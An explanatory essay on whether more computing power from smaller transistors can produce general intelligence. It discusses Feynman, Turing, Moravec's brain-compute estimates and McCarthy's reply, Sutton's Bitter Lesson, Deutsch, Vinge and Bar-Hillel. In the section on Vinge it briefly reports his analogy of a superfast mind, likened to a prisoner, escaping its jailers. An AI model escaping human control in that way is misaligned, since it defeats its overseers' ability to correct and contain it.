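# Is progress in hardware progress in mind? The dispute over miniaturisation, computing power and intelligence

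## What the claim says and what its terms mean

Miniaturisation means making components smaller, so that more of them fit in a machine and signals travel shorter distances. It has driven much of the growth in computing power since the 1950s. People who study computers, brains and minds disagree about whether this growth could ever amount to general intelligence, meaning competence across most cognitive tasks, including unfamiliar ones. Some think general intelligence requires something else, such as a program that nobody has found yet, a body, or perhaps a living organism.

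Richard Feynman's *There's Plenty of Room at the Bottom* (1960) contains an early statement of the hopeful view. It is the transcript of a lecture he gave to the American Physical Society on 29 December 1959. The lecture is now best known as a founding text of nanotechnology, though Toumey (2008), in *Reading Feynman Into Nanotechnology*, asks whether later readers projected that role onto it. Toumey reports that one listener recalled most of the audience thinking Feynman was trying to be funny.

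Only a few paragraphs of the lecture concern computers, which filled rooms at the time. Feynman wanted to build them from wires 10 or 100 atoms thick. He said that computers with "millions of times as many elements" could make judgments. They would have time to work out the best way to do a calculation before doing it, and they could choose, from experience, a better method than the one their programmers had supplied. They would also have "new qualitative features" in many other ways. He gave face recognition as an example of what machines then lacked. He could recognise a face at different distances and in different light, while no machine could tell nearly as fast even that a picture showed a man. He noted that the brain's elements are microscopic and far more numerous than a computer's.

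A machine with these abilities, made from the parts of 1959, would have to be about the size of the Pentagon. There might not be enough germanium in the world for its transistors. It would give off a great deal of heat and need as much power as the Tennessee Valley Authority, a large public power company, produced. It would also be slow, because no signal travels faster than light, which takes about a microsecond to cross 300 metres. That delay would hardly have mattered in 1959, when the newest large computer took 4.8 microseconds to do a simple addition, according to IBM's *7090 Data Processing System* (1959). Feynman was thinking of what happens "ultimately", when switches become so fast that the distance between them limits the computer's speed, and a faster computer has to be a smaller one.

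The physics in this argument has held up well. The step from more elements to judgment is much less secure, because Feynman left out the program. He saw that heads have more elements than computers and that heads recognise faces, and he inferred that more elements would give computers the same ability. But heads also differ from computers in other ways, one of which he named himself when answering a question at his August 1985 lecture in Tokyo, published as Feynman's *The Computing Machines in the Future* (2008). Each nerve cell connects to about a thousand others, whereas engineers connect a transistor to two or three. Counting elements can't show which of these differences explains why heads can recognise faces.

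### Why smaller parts give more compute

Compute is the amount of calculation a computer system has available or uses. The usual unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers that may have fractional parts. FLOP/s is the number of FLOPs a machine does per second.

Computers do all this calculation with switches. A transistor is an electrically controlled switch, and a few transistors wired together make a logic gate. A NAND gate, for instance, has two inputs and outputs 0 only when both are 1. Enough NAND gates, suitably connected, can carry out any computation that a digital computer can do. So if engineers fit more transistors into a machine, it can do more calculations at once.

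Smaller transistors are also faster and waste less energy. In Tokyo Feynman explained this by multiplying the energy *E* that a transistor loses by the time *t* that it takes to operate:

*E* × *t* ≈ *kT* × (*L*/*v*) × (*L*/*λ*) × *N*

Here *kT* is the energy of random thermal motion at temperature *T*, *L* is the length of the transistor, *v* is the speed of the electrons in it, *λ* is the average distance an electron travels between collisions, and *N* is the number of electrons inside. *L* appears twice in the product, so halving it divides the product by four. If *N* falls in proportion to the transistor's volume, halving every dimension also divides *N* by eight, and the product drops to one thirty-second of its original value. The rule no longer holds once the transistor is shorter than *λ*. Feynman thought that engineers could make transistors even smaller, but only with new designs.

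The 7090 could do about 68,000 floating-point additions a second, compared with 11,900 for its vacuum-tube predecessor, the 709. By IBM's account, the change to transistors also cut the need for power and air conditioning by as much as 70 per cent. NVIDIA's AI chip Rubin has 336 billion transistors. According to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia debuts Rubin chip with 336B transistors and 50 petaflops* (2026), it does 50 petaflops, or 50 million billion operations a second, which is some 700 billion times the 7090's rate. This overstates the gain, because Rubin's figure is for 4-bit numbers and the 7090 worked with 36-bit words. The large computers of 1959 had tens of thousands of transistors, so a single chip now has more elements than they did by roughly the multiple Feynman asked for.

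However, a company can also get more compute without smaller transistors, by buying more chips and running them together. A full rack of Rubin equipment, for example, has 220 trillion transistors. *There's plenty of room at the Top* (Leiserson, Thompson and colleagues, 2020) argues that silicon transistors cannot get much smaller and that further gains will have to come from software, algorithms and the way engineers lay out the hardware. An end to miniaturisation would therefore not by itself settle what more compute can do.

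### Programs, written and trained

A program consists of the instructions or learned parameters that determine what the hardware does. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the mathematician Alan Turing described a digital computer as having a store for information, an executive unit that does the individual operations, and a control that ensures that the instructions are carried out in the right order. The instructions are kept in the store as numbers. An instruction to add the number in position 6809 to the one in 4302 and put the result back in 4302 might be written as 6809430217, where the final 17 stands for the operation. Other instructions make the next step depend on a result, such as whether a certain position holds a zero, which lets a short program repeat its steps until some condition is met.

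Turing concluded that, given enough storage and the right program, one digital computer can do the work of any other, "considerations of speed apart". IBM's 7090, for example, could run programs written for the 709, and its internal processing was at least five times faster, so it produced the same answers sooner. But a millionfold speed-up cuts a century-long calculation to less than an hour, and many programs are worth running only on the faster machine.

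Turing expected hardware to be the lesser obstacle. He guessed that a machine would need about a billion binary digits of storage to pass for a person in typed conversation, and he thought this practicable. "The problem is mainly one of programming", he wrote. He produced about a thousand digits of program a day. At that rate, he estimated, sixty people working for fifty years might finish the job if they never threw anything away. He wanted a faster method, and suggested writing a simple program resembling a child's mind, which people could then teach, partly by reward and punishment.

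Modern AI developers do something in this spirit, and face recognition shows why. Feynman returned to that example in September 1985, in answers that Veisdal (2019) transcribes in *Richard Feynman on Artificial General Intelligence*. The obvious way to recognise a man called Jack is to compare each new picture with many stored pictures of him. This fails because the light, the distance and the tilt of the head differ in the new picture, and nobody could write rules that allowed for every such difference.

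In training, nobody writes those rules. Programmers build a model, a large mathematical formula with many adjustable numbers, the parameters, which usually start at random values. They feed it a picture, compare its answer with the correct name, and measure the error. A general procedure then works out, for each parameter, whether raising it slightly would increase or reduce the error, and shifts it accordingly:

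new value = old value − step size × slope of the error

After many repetitions on varied pictures, the parameters may produce right answers even for pictures not in the training set. Other systems learn by trial and error and receive a score instead of the correct answer. In both cases the developers may have little idea how the finished model gets its results. Turing anticipated this when he wrote that the teacher of a learning machine would often be largely ignorant of what goes on inside it.

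Training makes the distinction between hardware and program less clear. Every repetition takes compute, so a developer with more of it can use more parameters and more examples, and in that sense can get a better program. But people still have to devise the learning procedure. The objection that "the program is missing" could refer to a set of parameters that existing methods would find with more compute, or to a method that nobody has thought of. More chips help directly with finding the parameters, but help with the method only to the extent that they make it easier for researchers to try out ideas.

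### Four things that "intelligence" can mean

When Feynman was asked whether machines would ever think like people and be more intelligent than people, he treated these as two separate questions. He did not expect machines to think as people do, much as engineers who want a fast land vehicle use wheels instead of copying a cheetah's legs. He said someone would have to define intelligence before the second question could be answered.

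Definitions of intelligence differ mostly in how much they require. An automatic passport gate, for example, is competent at its task if it admits the right travellers and stops the others. General intelligence, in the sense used here, is competence across most cognitive tasks. Turing's test of typed conversation also measures competence, since the judge sees only the answers.

Understanding is a grasp of what symbols are about and why things happen. To understand what it does, the gate would need some grasp that the patterns it compares are faces, and that faces belong to people who grow older. It is disputed whether enough competence would settle whether it has this grasp. Minsky (1982) wrote in *Why People Think Computers Can't* that most people would put a computer's successes down to a superficial imitation of human intelligence. He was reporting a common opinion, which shows how easily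 people grant a machine competence while denying that it thinks.

Agency is the capacity to pursue goals by choosing actions. The gate has almost none, while a program that plans a journey and books the tickets has more. People disagree about whether the goals must be the system's own or may come from its makers.

A system is conscious if it has any experience at all. Most of the dispute over hardware does not depend on consciousness, because a machine that could do nearly all human intellectual work would have the same effects on the world whether or not it was conscious. Consciousness matters when an argument relies on it, as when a philosopher claims that nothing can understand without being conscious.

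### The weak claim and the strong claim

People who doubt that better chips will ever make a mind may mean either of two things. The weak claim is that more hardware is not enough, because a mind also needs the right program. Someone who accepts only this claim can consistently expect intelligent machines next year, if researchers find the program. The strong claim is that no computer would be a mind, whatever its size, speed or program. This claim still allows that an artificial organism could have a mind if it worked in some way other than by running a program.

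The weak claim depends on the difference between a necessary condition, without which a result cannot occur, and a sufficient condition, which guarantees the result. Fuel is necessary for a petrol car to run, but it isn't sufficient, because a car with a full tank may still not run.

Suppose three people are arguing about a phone that unlocks when its owner looks at it. An engineer says that computing power is what counts, because phones couldn't do this until chips became fast enough. A programmer objects that the same chip can't recognise anyone until someone has trained a model to run on it. Both can be right, because the engineer has argued that computing power is necessary and the programmer that it is not sufficient. A philosopher then says that the phone doesn't recognise its owner at all and only matches patterns of numbers. This objection is about understanding, and if it is sound,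 neither a faster chip nor a better model would answer it.

There are three main positions on these claims. The first is that computing power brings intelligence. The roboticist Hans Moravec argued that once machines have roughly the capacity of a brain, the programs will follow without great difficulty. The second is that the program is missing, because present methods lack some essential idea and more compute will mostly give more of what they already do. The third is that computation is the wrong kind of thing to make a mind. The philosopher John Searle's Chinese room thought experiment is meant to show that a computer could handle symbols perfectly by rule and still understand none of them.

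An intermediate view holds that hardware and ideas depend on each other, and Feynman's remarks of 1985 lend it some support. He complained that nobody had a definite procedure for recognising people that worked at all, or at least none that worked at a reasonable speed. A good method that would need a thousand years on the available machine can look like one that doesn't work, so a researcher may never learn that it was good. Hardware also depends on ideas. Feynman told his Tokyo audience that computers with many processors working in parallel could not make effective use of old programs, and that people had to rethink the problem and write new ones.

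Image recognition later combined advances in hardware and method. Graphics processing units, or GPUs, are chips that do many simple calculations at once. According to *A high-bias, low-variance introduction to Machine Learning for physicists* (2018), their most prominent early use for training large models came with the success of ImageNet, a project in which programs learned to sort photographs by what they showed. That success depended on both a method that could exploit the chips and chips fast enough to make the method practical, so it is hard to credit either alone.

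## The view that enough computing power brings intelligence

Decades before ImageNet, Hans Moravec thought that computing power mattered more than methods. In the early 1970s he was a student at Stanford, trying to make a computer judge distance from pairs of pictures. The laboratory's mainframe, a PDP-10, did just under a million instructions a second, far too slow for the job. The orthodox view in AI was that such machines were good enough and that the field lacked theory. Moravec's adviser, John McCarthy, joked that the field needed two Newtons and three Einsteins, as Moravec (2004) recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution*.

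Moravec argued in *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence*, an essay dated 12 May 1976, that artificial intelligence needed a much more powerful computer.

Moravec's essay starts by arguing that intelligence has evolved more than once. Octopuses are molluscs, and the ancestor they share with humans was something like a hydra, with a primitive net of nerves. Yet they learn quickly. In one film that Moravec describes, an octopus probes a corked fishbowl with a lobster inside, goes back to its lair repeatedly, and finally grips the bowl and pulls the cork. Birds parted from the human line about 300 million years ago. Most of them do better at certain learning tasks than any mammals except the higher primates, using forebrain regions that mammals lack. Moravec reasoned that if blind evolution has produced intelligence several times, engineers should be able to produce it too, and in much less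 time.

The intelligence of octopuses and crows is good evidence that intelligence was not a single lucky accident. It is weaker evidence about how hard intelligence is to build. Both animals inherited nerve cells, and many of the difficult steps may have evolved before their lines separated. There were then hundreds of millions of years for the rest to evolve.

### A million times too weak

Moravec argued that AI researchers had got so little out of their computers because the machines were about a million times too weak, a figure he worked out from human vision.

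His unit was the "simple operator", one pass over a picture that does the same small calculation at every point, such as subtracting the average brightness of the surrounding area. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, so he treated what the eye sends to the brain as a picture of a million points. The visual cortex is about a thousand times as thick as the layer of neurons that applies one operator, so he supposed that it applies a thousand operators to each picture. The eye takes in about ten pictures a second:

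1,000 operators × 10 pictures a second = 10,000 operators a second

A carefully hand-coded program on the PDP-10 took at least 10 seconds to apply one operator to a picture of 256 by 256 points. That is a sixteenth of a million points, so a full-sized picture would take 160 seconds. The shortfall is therefore

10,000 × 160 = 1.6 million

Moravec then reduced this to 100,000, because a general-purpose computer does not need to apply every operator to every part of every picture. The weakest step concerns the cortex. Researchers knew fairly well what the neurons near the retina computed, but Moravec assumed that the deeper layers performed operations of similar size just as intensively.

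Moravec separately estimated the power of the whole brain at about a million PDP-10s. He counted 40 billion neurons, each able to switch on or off once a millisecond, which gives 40 trillion bits a second, against at most 10 million for the computer. This comparison overstates the brain's advantage, because Moravec lowered the PDP-10's figure to account for different sequences of instructions that end in the same result, but made no such deduction for neurons.

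He thought the shortage of computing power was distorting AI research. He claimed that brute-force solutions to most AI problems were already known, but that nobody had enough computing power to run them. Researchers therefore looked for more efficient methods, which might not exist. With more power, they could compare rival schemes by running them. They could also write programs faster, because a program that wastes computing time is usually easier to write. He estimated that a program in interpreted Lisp, a convenient language for AI work, would need 10 to 100 times as many machines as one coded by hand.

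He drew an analogy with flight. Birds, bats and insects had shown that flight was possible, but engineers without a strong, light engine found it "heartbreakingly difficult". He wrote that "with enough power anything will fly", even a shingle, and that engineers can refine the aerodynamics once they have some bad aeroplanes to learn from.

Moravec expected enough computing power to be available soon. In 1976, a million dollars would buy about a thousand machines roughly as powerful as a PDP-10. He forecast that ten years later it would buy the equivalent of a million, at a dollar each. By the figures he gave later, the computing power of one PDP-10 still cost about $1,000 in 1990.

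### McCarthy's reply

McCarthy replied within three weeks, in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976). He saw no guarantee that the AI ideas of the time would produce human-level intelligence, or human-level vision, even with a billion times the existing computing power, a thousand times more than Moravec was asking for. He also thought that the computers of 1976 could reach human-level intelligence, and perhaps human-level vision, if programmed well enough. But he conceded that the shortest path to AI "may well include" Moravec's million-fold increase.

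He called the claim about known brute-force solutions "simply false" and used Moravec's own figures to argue against it. A slow computer gives the same answer as a fast one but takes longer. Applying all thousand operators to one picture would take the PDP-10 160,000 seconds, or a little under two days, and Moravec had already used several times that much computer time. The newer KL-10 would need about nine hours, so if Moravec had a brute-force method for vision, he could run it overnight on a single picture and show people the result.

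This is a strong objection to what Moravec had written, since it suggests that he lacked a program as well as a powerful enough machine. It is much weaker against training, which neither of them discussed. At 160,000 seconds per picture, the PDP-10 would have needed about 5,000 years for a single pass through a million training pictures, so nobody in 1976 could have tested whether training on that scale worked.

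Part of the disagreement is still open. A billion PDP-10s would do roughly a million billion instructions a second, and NVIDIA's Rubin chip does some fifty times as many operations, though simpler ones. But developers changed their programs along with the hardware and don't run the AI programs of 1976 on it, so nobody knows what a billion times the power would have done for the older ideas. McCarthy's claim about the computers of 1976 is also untested and very hard to refute, because nobody can try every possible program.

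In his April 2000 essay *Ripples and Puddles*, Moravec came to accept that McCarthy might be right, and that existing computers could perhaps run a humanlike intelligence in some highly abstract form after lifetimes of work by geniuses. He still found the idea "preposterous for sensing", because eyes and ears deliver megabytes of data every second and a program has to weigh many guesses about what the data mean.

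### The forecast of 1998

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, started again from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. He measured computers in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second. The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes

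1,000,000 × 100 × 10 = 1 billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS

The brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina, which gives 100 million MIPS for the whole brain. Moravec expected a computer of that power to cost about $1,000 before 2030. He gave miniaturisation as the main reason.

This was his third estimate, and each had been about ten times the one before.

| When | How Moravec estimated the brain's work | Operations a second | When he expected the hardware |
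|---|---|---|---|
| 1970s | Switching in the brain compared with switching in circuits | 1 trillion | In about ten years, with a huge project |
| 1988 | Retina, scaled up by number of neurons | 10 trillion | In a $10,000 computer by about 2020 or 2030 |
| 1998 | Retina, scaled up by volume | 100 trillion | In a $1,000 computer by about 2030 |

Moravec's estimates may still be far off, and other researchers have since produced very different ones. But if computing power doubles every year, as he thought it was doing in the late 1990s, a tenfold error in the estimate moves the date by only a little more than three years.

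Moravec used computer chess to check his estimate of the brain's computing power. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. An ordinary computer needs about 16,000 instructions to examine each position, so Deep Blue's chess performance was equivalent to about 3 million MIPS, or a thirtieth of Moravec's figure for a brain. He found it plausible that Kasparov's brain was one thirtieth efficient at chess. But nobody had measured that efficiency, and if Deep Blue had needed ten times the power, an efficiency of one third might also have seemed plausible.

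Moravec drew a better argument from the history of AI, claiming that AI programs tend to improve as fast as researchers get access to faster hardware. AI made slow progress between 1960 and 1990 even though computers improved enormously, and he explained this by arguing that AI researchers weren't using the faster machines. As computers became cheaper, funding tightened and more groups shared it, so each group bought cheaper machines. An AI program in 1990 typically ran at about 1 MIPS, much as it had in 1960. Then the power available to each program began to double every year, reaching about 500 MIPS in 1998, and machines began to read text, recognise speech and drive long distances.

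Chess provides a rough comparison. Computer companies liked the publicity and lent chess programmers their biggest machines throughout the lean decades, and chess programs improved steadily. Moravec credited the improvement to a few good ideas and, above all, to a ten-million-fold increase in the number of move sequences a machine could explore.

This fits his claim well, although chess is unusually well suited to brute force, and methods were changing in other fields too. Moravec noted that when computers ran at 10 MIPS, programs for reading print relied on hand-built detectors for parts of letters. Above 100 MIPS, programs appeared that learned unfamiliar typefaces from examples. More power made learning practical, but people still had to work out how to make a program learn.

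The hardware forecast has held up much better than the one from 1976. *30 Questions for Hans Moravec* (2026) calls his 1988 version remarkably accurate, but asks whether he was right for the wrong reasons. Moravec mostly estimated the computing power needed to run a mind, whereas modern developers use enormous amounts of compute for training so that the finished model needs little to run. He partly foresaw this in 1998, when he described factory supercomputers, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as a robot's own computer, that would learn from large sets of examples and pass the results on to the robots.

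In *Rise of the Robots*, Moravec predicted that machines would rival human intelligence by about 2050, some twenty years after the hardware was ready. He told New York magazine in 2026 that his 1988 forecast was more or less on track, according to Infobae's *En 1988 anticipó inteligencia artificial de nivel humano en 2028* (2026). Huxiu's *汉斯·莫拉维克：AI预言成真，但人类可能无法控制神经网络* (2026) reports that he also admitted he had been wrong to expect advanced AI to consist of modules that people coded for particular functions, and had not foreseen that neural networks would develop their abilities from data.

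He also seems to have got the order wrong. In 2000 he expected robots to come first, with the minds of lizards, then of small mammals and primates, and finally of people. He doubted that reasoning programs would acquire broad common sense through words. Language models now write code, while robots still struggle with ordinary physical tasks. The computing power arrived roughly when he predicted, but researchers used it to produce abilities in a way he hadn't expected.

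### Graphics processors and old algorithms

Neural networks provided the best evidence yet for Moravec's view. Programmers had long known how to train them by the procedure described earlier, called backpropagation, but large networks took too long to train on ordinary processors. Between 2009 and 2012, researchers moved training to graphics processors. Scaruffi (2018), in *Intelligence is not Artificial*, dates the turning point to papers by Andrew Ng's group at Stanford in 2009 and Jürgen Schmidhuber's group in Switzerland in 2010.

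The Swiss paper, *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition* (2010), describes an almost pure test of hardware. The researchers took what they called an "ancient algorithm" and ran it on graphics cards, which trained large networks more than 40 times as fast as standard processors did. Each network needed over a million billion adjustments to its parameters, and a card could make up to five billion a second. At that rate, training takes a little over two days. A processor 40 times slower would need about three months, which is too long for a researcher to try many ideas.

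The test was MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The best error rate anyone else had achieved, 0.4 per cent, had stood for seven years. The plain network got 0.35 per cent, according to Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2011), in *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Committee of Deep Neural Nets on GPUs*. That is only five fewer mistakes in every 10,000 digits, but it matters more that the network beat specialised designs, combinations of several kinds of classifier, and other much more complicated methods.

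The researchers concluded that progress in hardware "may be more important" than progress in algorithms and software, though they thought the most successful future methods would combine the best of both. Their next result supports the second point. In 2011 they reduced the error to 0.31 per cent with a committee of networks, which required both more computing and the idea of combining networks.

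Scaruffi, a critic of modern AI, agrees that fast processors mattered more than refinements to network design, but he doesn't think the result deserves to be called intelligence. He estimates that AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, used about 440,000 watts, while a human brain runs on 20 and can also do other tasks, such as cooking a meal. This is a fair complaint about efficiency, but it doesn't show that brute force fails, since AlphaGo played Go extremely well.

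Scaruffi also mentions training data, which Moravec's calculations left out. In 2012 a team from Google and Stanford used 16,000 processors to train a network with more than a billion connections on millions of still frames from internet videos, and the network learned to pick out cats. Even with those processors, Moravec would have had nothing comparable to train on in 1976.

### The Bitter Lesson

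In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argues from this kind of experience that general methods which can use more and more computation are the most effective in the end, by a large margin. Richard Sutton is one of the founders of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn by trial and error.

His explanation is that a research project lasts only a few years, and over that period researchers treat the power of their computers as more or less fixed. If it were fixed, the obvious way to improve a program would be to build in what people know about the problem. This usually works at first. But computation keeps getting cheaper, and programs full of human knowledge tend to be complicated in ways that make it hard for them to use the extra power. They stop improving, and a simpler method overtakes them. Sutton names learning and search (trying out many possibilities) as the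 two methods that seem able to use unlimited computation.

In chess, most researchers had tried to use human understanding of the game, and they were dismayed when Deep Blue won by searching very deeply with special hardware. Go researchers had put enormous effort into avoiding search. About twenty years after the chess result, that effort proved useless or worse when others combined large-scale search with programs that learned to judge positions by playing against themselves. In a speech-recognition competition in the 1970s, systems that used knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract lost to statistical systems that did much more computation. Early vision programs looked for edges and simple solid shapes, but neural networks later did far better with very few assumptions about images.

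Moravec, however, based his brain estimates on hand-coded edge detectors, which belong to the approach that Sutton says lost.

In *Reflections on 2025*, Albanie (2025) recalls spending months at Oxford designing vision models with clever built-in assumptions. In early 2021 a simple system beat them because it used far more compute in training, and he spent an afternoon walking round a park in shock. He now calls his position "the Compute Theory of Everything" and traces it to Moravec's 1976 essay.

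Sutton's examples show that general methods which can use more computation have beaten methods that rely on human knowledge, in fields where it is easy to tell which method won. They don't show that more computation would have rescued a bad general method, and the winning systems contained ideas as well as computation. Deep Blue used stored openings and endings, and grandmasters helped tune how it scored positions. The statistical speech systems depended on a mathematical model of how hidden causes produce sequences of sounds. Modern vision networks use convolution, which applies the same small detector all over a picture, and this builds in the human knowledge that an object is the same kind of thing wherever it appears. Sutton wants people to build in methods of discovery instead of their own discoveries, which leaves open whether anyone yet has all the methods that general intelligence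 needs.

### What the view asserts, and whether anything will fly

People who hold this view agree that a computer needs a program to become intelligent, and in that sense they accept the weak claim. They think that enough power makes simple, general methods work where they used to fail, and that it makes ideas easier to test, so researchers find good programs sooner.

Moravec's 2000 essay explains how computing power can make up for a lack of understanding. Someone with good models of neurons and a complete wiring diagram of a brain could simulate the brain neuron by neuron without any theory of how it thinks, though this might take far more than 100 trillion calculations a second. A programmer who understood what each group of a few hundred neurons did could get the same behaviour with less power, and one who understood thought in general might need very little. But even the crudest method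 requires the neuron models and the wiring diagram, which faster chips don't supply by themselves.

The flight analogy is right that birds proved flight possible, and that engineers can't tell a good wing from a bad one if nothing they build leaves the ground. But Moravec chose an awkward example of too little power, the steam-powered aircraft of the American astronomer Samuel Langley. By 1903 Langley had a full-sized machine with a petrol engine of about 52 horsepower, and it crashed into the Potomac twice. Nine days after the second crash, the Wright brothers flew with about 12 horsepower.

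The Wrights needed their engine, since a glider can't keep itself up for long in still air. But they had also spent years working out wings and controls with kites, gliders and a wind tunnel. These cheap experiments support Moravec's claim that progress comes from testing many ideas, but they count against the shingle example. A shingle will leave the ground with enough thrust, but nobody can steer it, and an aeroplane is useful because it goes where the pilot wants.

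The analogy also fails because engineers understand the forces involved in flight well enough to calculate how much thrust will lift a given weight on a given wing, while nobody has a comparable theory of how much compute a given program needs in order to think. The closest substitutes are scaling laws, which are measured relationships between a model's compute and its prediction errors. Moravec's figure of 100 million MIPS is an estimate of how much work a brain does, not of how much of that work is needed for thinking.

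## The view that the missing part is the program, not the machine

Moravec tried to work out how much calculation a brain does. On the second view, a computer that could do that much calculation would still need the right instructions, and nobody knows what they are. People who hold this view doubt that faster machines will help much in finding them.

### Any computer can run any program

The argument begins with universality, the ability of one general-purpose computer to do the work of any other, given enough time and memory. Even the mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed in the nineteenth century but never finished was universal in this sense. Turing pointed out that, with enough speed and storage, it could have mimicked any digital machine, including one that thinks, if such a machine is possible.

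Turing gives the example of a wheel that clicks through three positions, one a second, unless someone stops it with a lever. A lamp lights at one of the positions. A short table describes this machine completely, giving the wheel's next position for each position of the wheel and lever, and the lamp's state for each position of the wheel. A computer can store the table, look up each step and report when the lamp would be on. It can do the same for another digital computer, whose table is enormously longer but works in the same way.

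A faster chip gets through the same operations sooner, and a bigger memory holds more data, but neither gives a computer a new kind of operation. A modern language model with 70 billion parameters needs about two operations per parameter, or 140 billion, to produce one word or piece of a word. IBM's 7090, at 68,000 operations a second, would take about 24 days to do that. Given enough time and far more storage than it had, the 7090 would produce the same words as a modern chip.

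This is a sound argument about what computers can compute, though many programs are useful only on a fast machine. Universality rules out the idea that a big enough computer would be intelligent no matter what program it ran.

Turing thought the problem was mainly one of programming and that computers probably did not need to be faster, since their parts already worked about a thousand times as fast as nerve cells. His view now looks too hopeful, because a model with 70 billion parameters, at 16 bits each, takes up over a trillion bits, about a thousand times the storage he guessed a machine would need to pass for a person. Either conversation needs more storage than he thought or present programs waste most of what they use, and nobody knows which.

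### A program for creating explanations

David Deutsch, a physicist and a pioneer of quantum computing, put forward the most ambitious version of this view in an essay carried by the Oxford Martin School (2012). He argued that artificial general intelligence, or AGI, must be possible because a general-purpose computer, given enough time and memory, can emulate any physical object at any level of detail. This goes beyond the example of the wheel, which moves in definite steps. Turing accepted that the nervous system doesn't work that way, so Deutsch must also claim that the laws of physics let a computer imitate it closely enough.

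Deutsch thinks that people are the only animals that can create new explanations. Apes can learn useful behaviours from one another, but on his account they never understand what the behaviours are for. People create explanations by guessing and then criticising their guesses, an idea he took from Karl Popper, the philosopher of science, who denied that anyone gets theories by generalising from observations. Nobody has worked out in detail what a program would have to do to guess and criticise in this way, and Deutsch considers that a problem for philosophy, not for computer science or brain research. He had no hope for machines that turn rewards and punishments into ideas, and compared the attempt to curing infections by balancing bodily humours.

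He also thought the missing idea might be small. Humans have the ability and apes lack it, so he reasoned that the information needed to produce it must lie in the relatively few differences between human and chimpanzee DNA. He found it plausible that a single idea would be enough, though it would have to be one of the best ever.

The DNA argument is weaker than it looks. The few genetic differences between humans and chimpanzees act on an animal that already has eyes, a memory and a large brain, while a programmer who starts from nothing has none of these. A small genetic change could also make a brain grow bigger. The human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's, so the DNA evidence fits Deutsch's view about as well as it fits the view that size matters.

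Deutsch wrote in a 2012 essay that nobody was any better at programming an AGI than Turing would have been. He made the point again in a later talk, *Knowledge Creation and its Risks*: "Progress in AI is not progress in AGI." He gives no test for telling a new explanation from a clever rearrangement of old ones, so it is hard to say what evidence would change his mind. New mathematical proofs by AI systems are at least a harder case for him than anything that existed in 2012.

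### A dog's mind run very fast

In *Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) asked readers to imagine a dog's mind running at very high speed, and whether a thousand years of a dog's life would add up to any human insight. At a million times normal speed, those years would take about nine hours. The dog might become very good at catching balls, but most people would not expect it to wonder why things fall.

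Vinge used the dog to distinguish two ways a machine might surpass people. A weakly superhuman mind would think like a human being but much faster. A strongly superhuman mind would be better in quality, though he admitted it was hard to say what that would be like. He thought even weak superhumanity could be dangerous. A prisoner who thought a million times faster than his jailers would have years to plan for every few minutes of theirs, and would probably escape.

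Vinge's thought experiment works because it changes only the speed of the dog's mind. A real dog can learn, but only within limits that extra time doesn't remove. AI developers, however, usually use better chips to train a larger model, and rarely to run last year's model a million times faster. The closer comparison would be with an animal that had a bigger brain, a case the experiment doesn't cover.

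Vinge based his forecast of greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030 on the steady improvement in computer hardware. He expected the software to be tricky, with many false starts, and concluded that this intelligence would arrive only once machines were substantially more powerful than brains. Someone who believes the program is the missing part can therefore still use hardware trends to forecast progress, since false starts take less time on faster machines.

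Vinge was less sure how much more powerful the hardware had to become. At a workshop on thinking machines in August 1992, one minority thought the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the brain's computing power. Another minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than people generally believe, which could leave computers short by a factor of ten billion. Vinge thought that if the second group was right, hardware might stop improving long before anything "woke up".

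### The first-step fallacy

Forecasts like Vinge's extend a line of past progress towards a goal. In the 1960s the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel criticised AI researchers for doing this carelessly. They took an early success as evidence that more of the same would get them to the goal, a mistake he called the first-step fallacy. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus repeated the criticism and compared them to a man who climbs a hill and thinks he will reach the sky if he keeps going. The mistake is tempting because each step does take the climber nearer to the sky, but he can get no higher than the top of the hill.

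Extrapolation is often sound, especially when the goal is measured on the same scale as the progress. Computers' chess ratings rose as they searched more positions, and the world champion's rating was higher on the same scale. Someone who extended that trend in the 1980s had good reason to expect a computer to beat the champion, but no reason to expect it to gain unrelated abilities, such as writing a letter. Extrapolation is also more reliable when we know why a quantity is rising. Engineers could explain why smaller transistors were faster, so they could also see what would eventually stop the improvement.

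Researchers can extend the trend lines of modern AI's scaling laws a little way and get a decent forecast of a model's prediction errors. To forecast general intelligence, they need separate evidence that smaller errors bring wider abilities.

Bar-Hillel worked on machine translation, and the history of that field doesn't fully support either side. In 1960 he argued that a computer could not reliably translate "The box was in the pen", from a story about a child looking for a toy box. A translator has to realise that the pen is a playpen, because a box doesn't fit inside a writing pen. Bar-Hillel thought a computer would need a whole encyclopedia's worth of knowledge to do this, and he dismissed the idea of giving it one. He was right that better dictionaries and grammar rules would not be enough. But language models now handle such sentences easily, because they have learned the necessary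 knowledge from huge amounts of text. Machine translation researchers in 1960 had poor reasons for their optimism, but their goal was reachable by another method and with vastly more compute.

### Why software might not follow the hardware

Scaruffi complains that forecasts of superhuman machines are mostly arguments about hardware and contain little about software. He observes that people have tended to underestimate future progress in computer hardware and overestimate it in software. He agrees that AI has made a lot of progress, but mainly because processors became cheaper, smaller and faster, and because people built more orderly environments for machines to work in. He does not rule out AGI, but thinks it would take a major revolution in the field.

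Moravec could have accepted nearly all of this. He too thought that AI had improved because of hardware, but he took that as a reason to expect more progress, while Scaruffi takes it as a sign that nobody has had the big idea.

Scaruffi's best-known evidence doesn't support him much. He says it is hard to name a program today that nobody could have written fifty years ago in Fortran, an early programming language. That is true, but it follows from universality. People could write Deutsch's program for creating explanations in Fortran too, if they knew what to write, and nobody would conclude that it contained no new idea. Scaruffi also wrote in 2018 that no software could write other software, but language models now do this.

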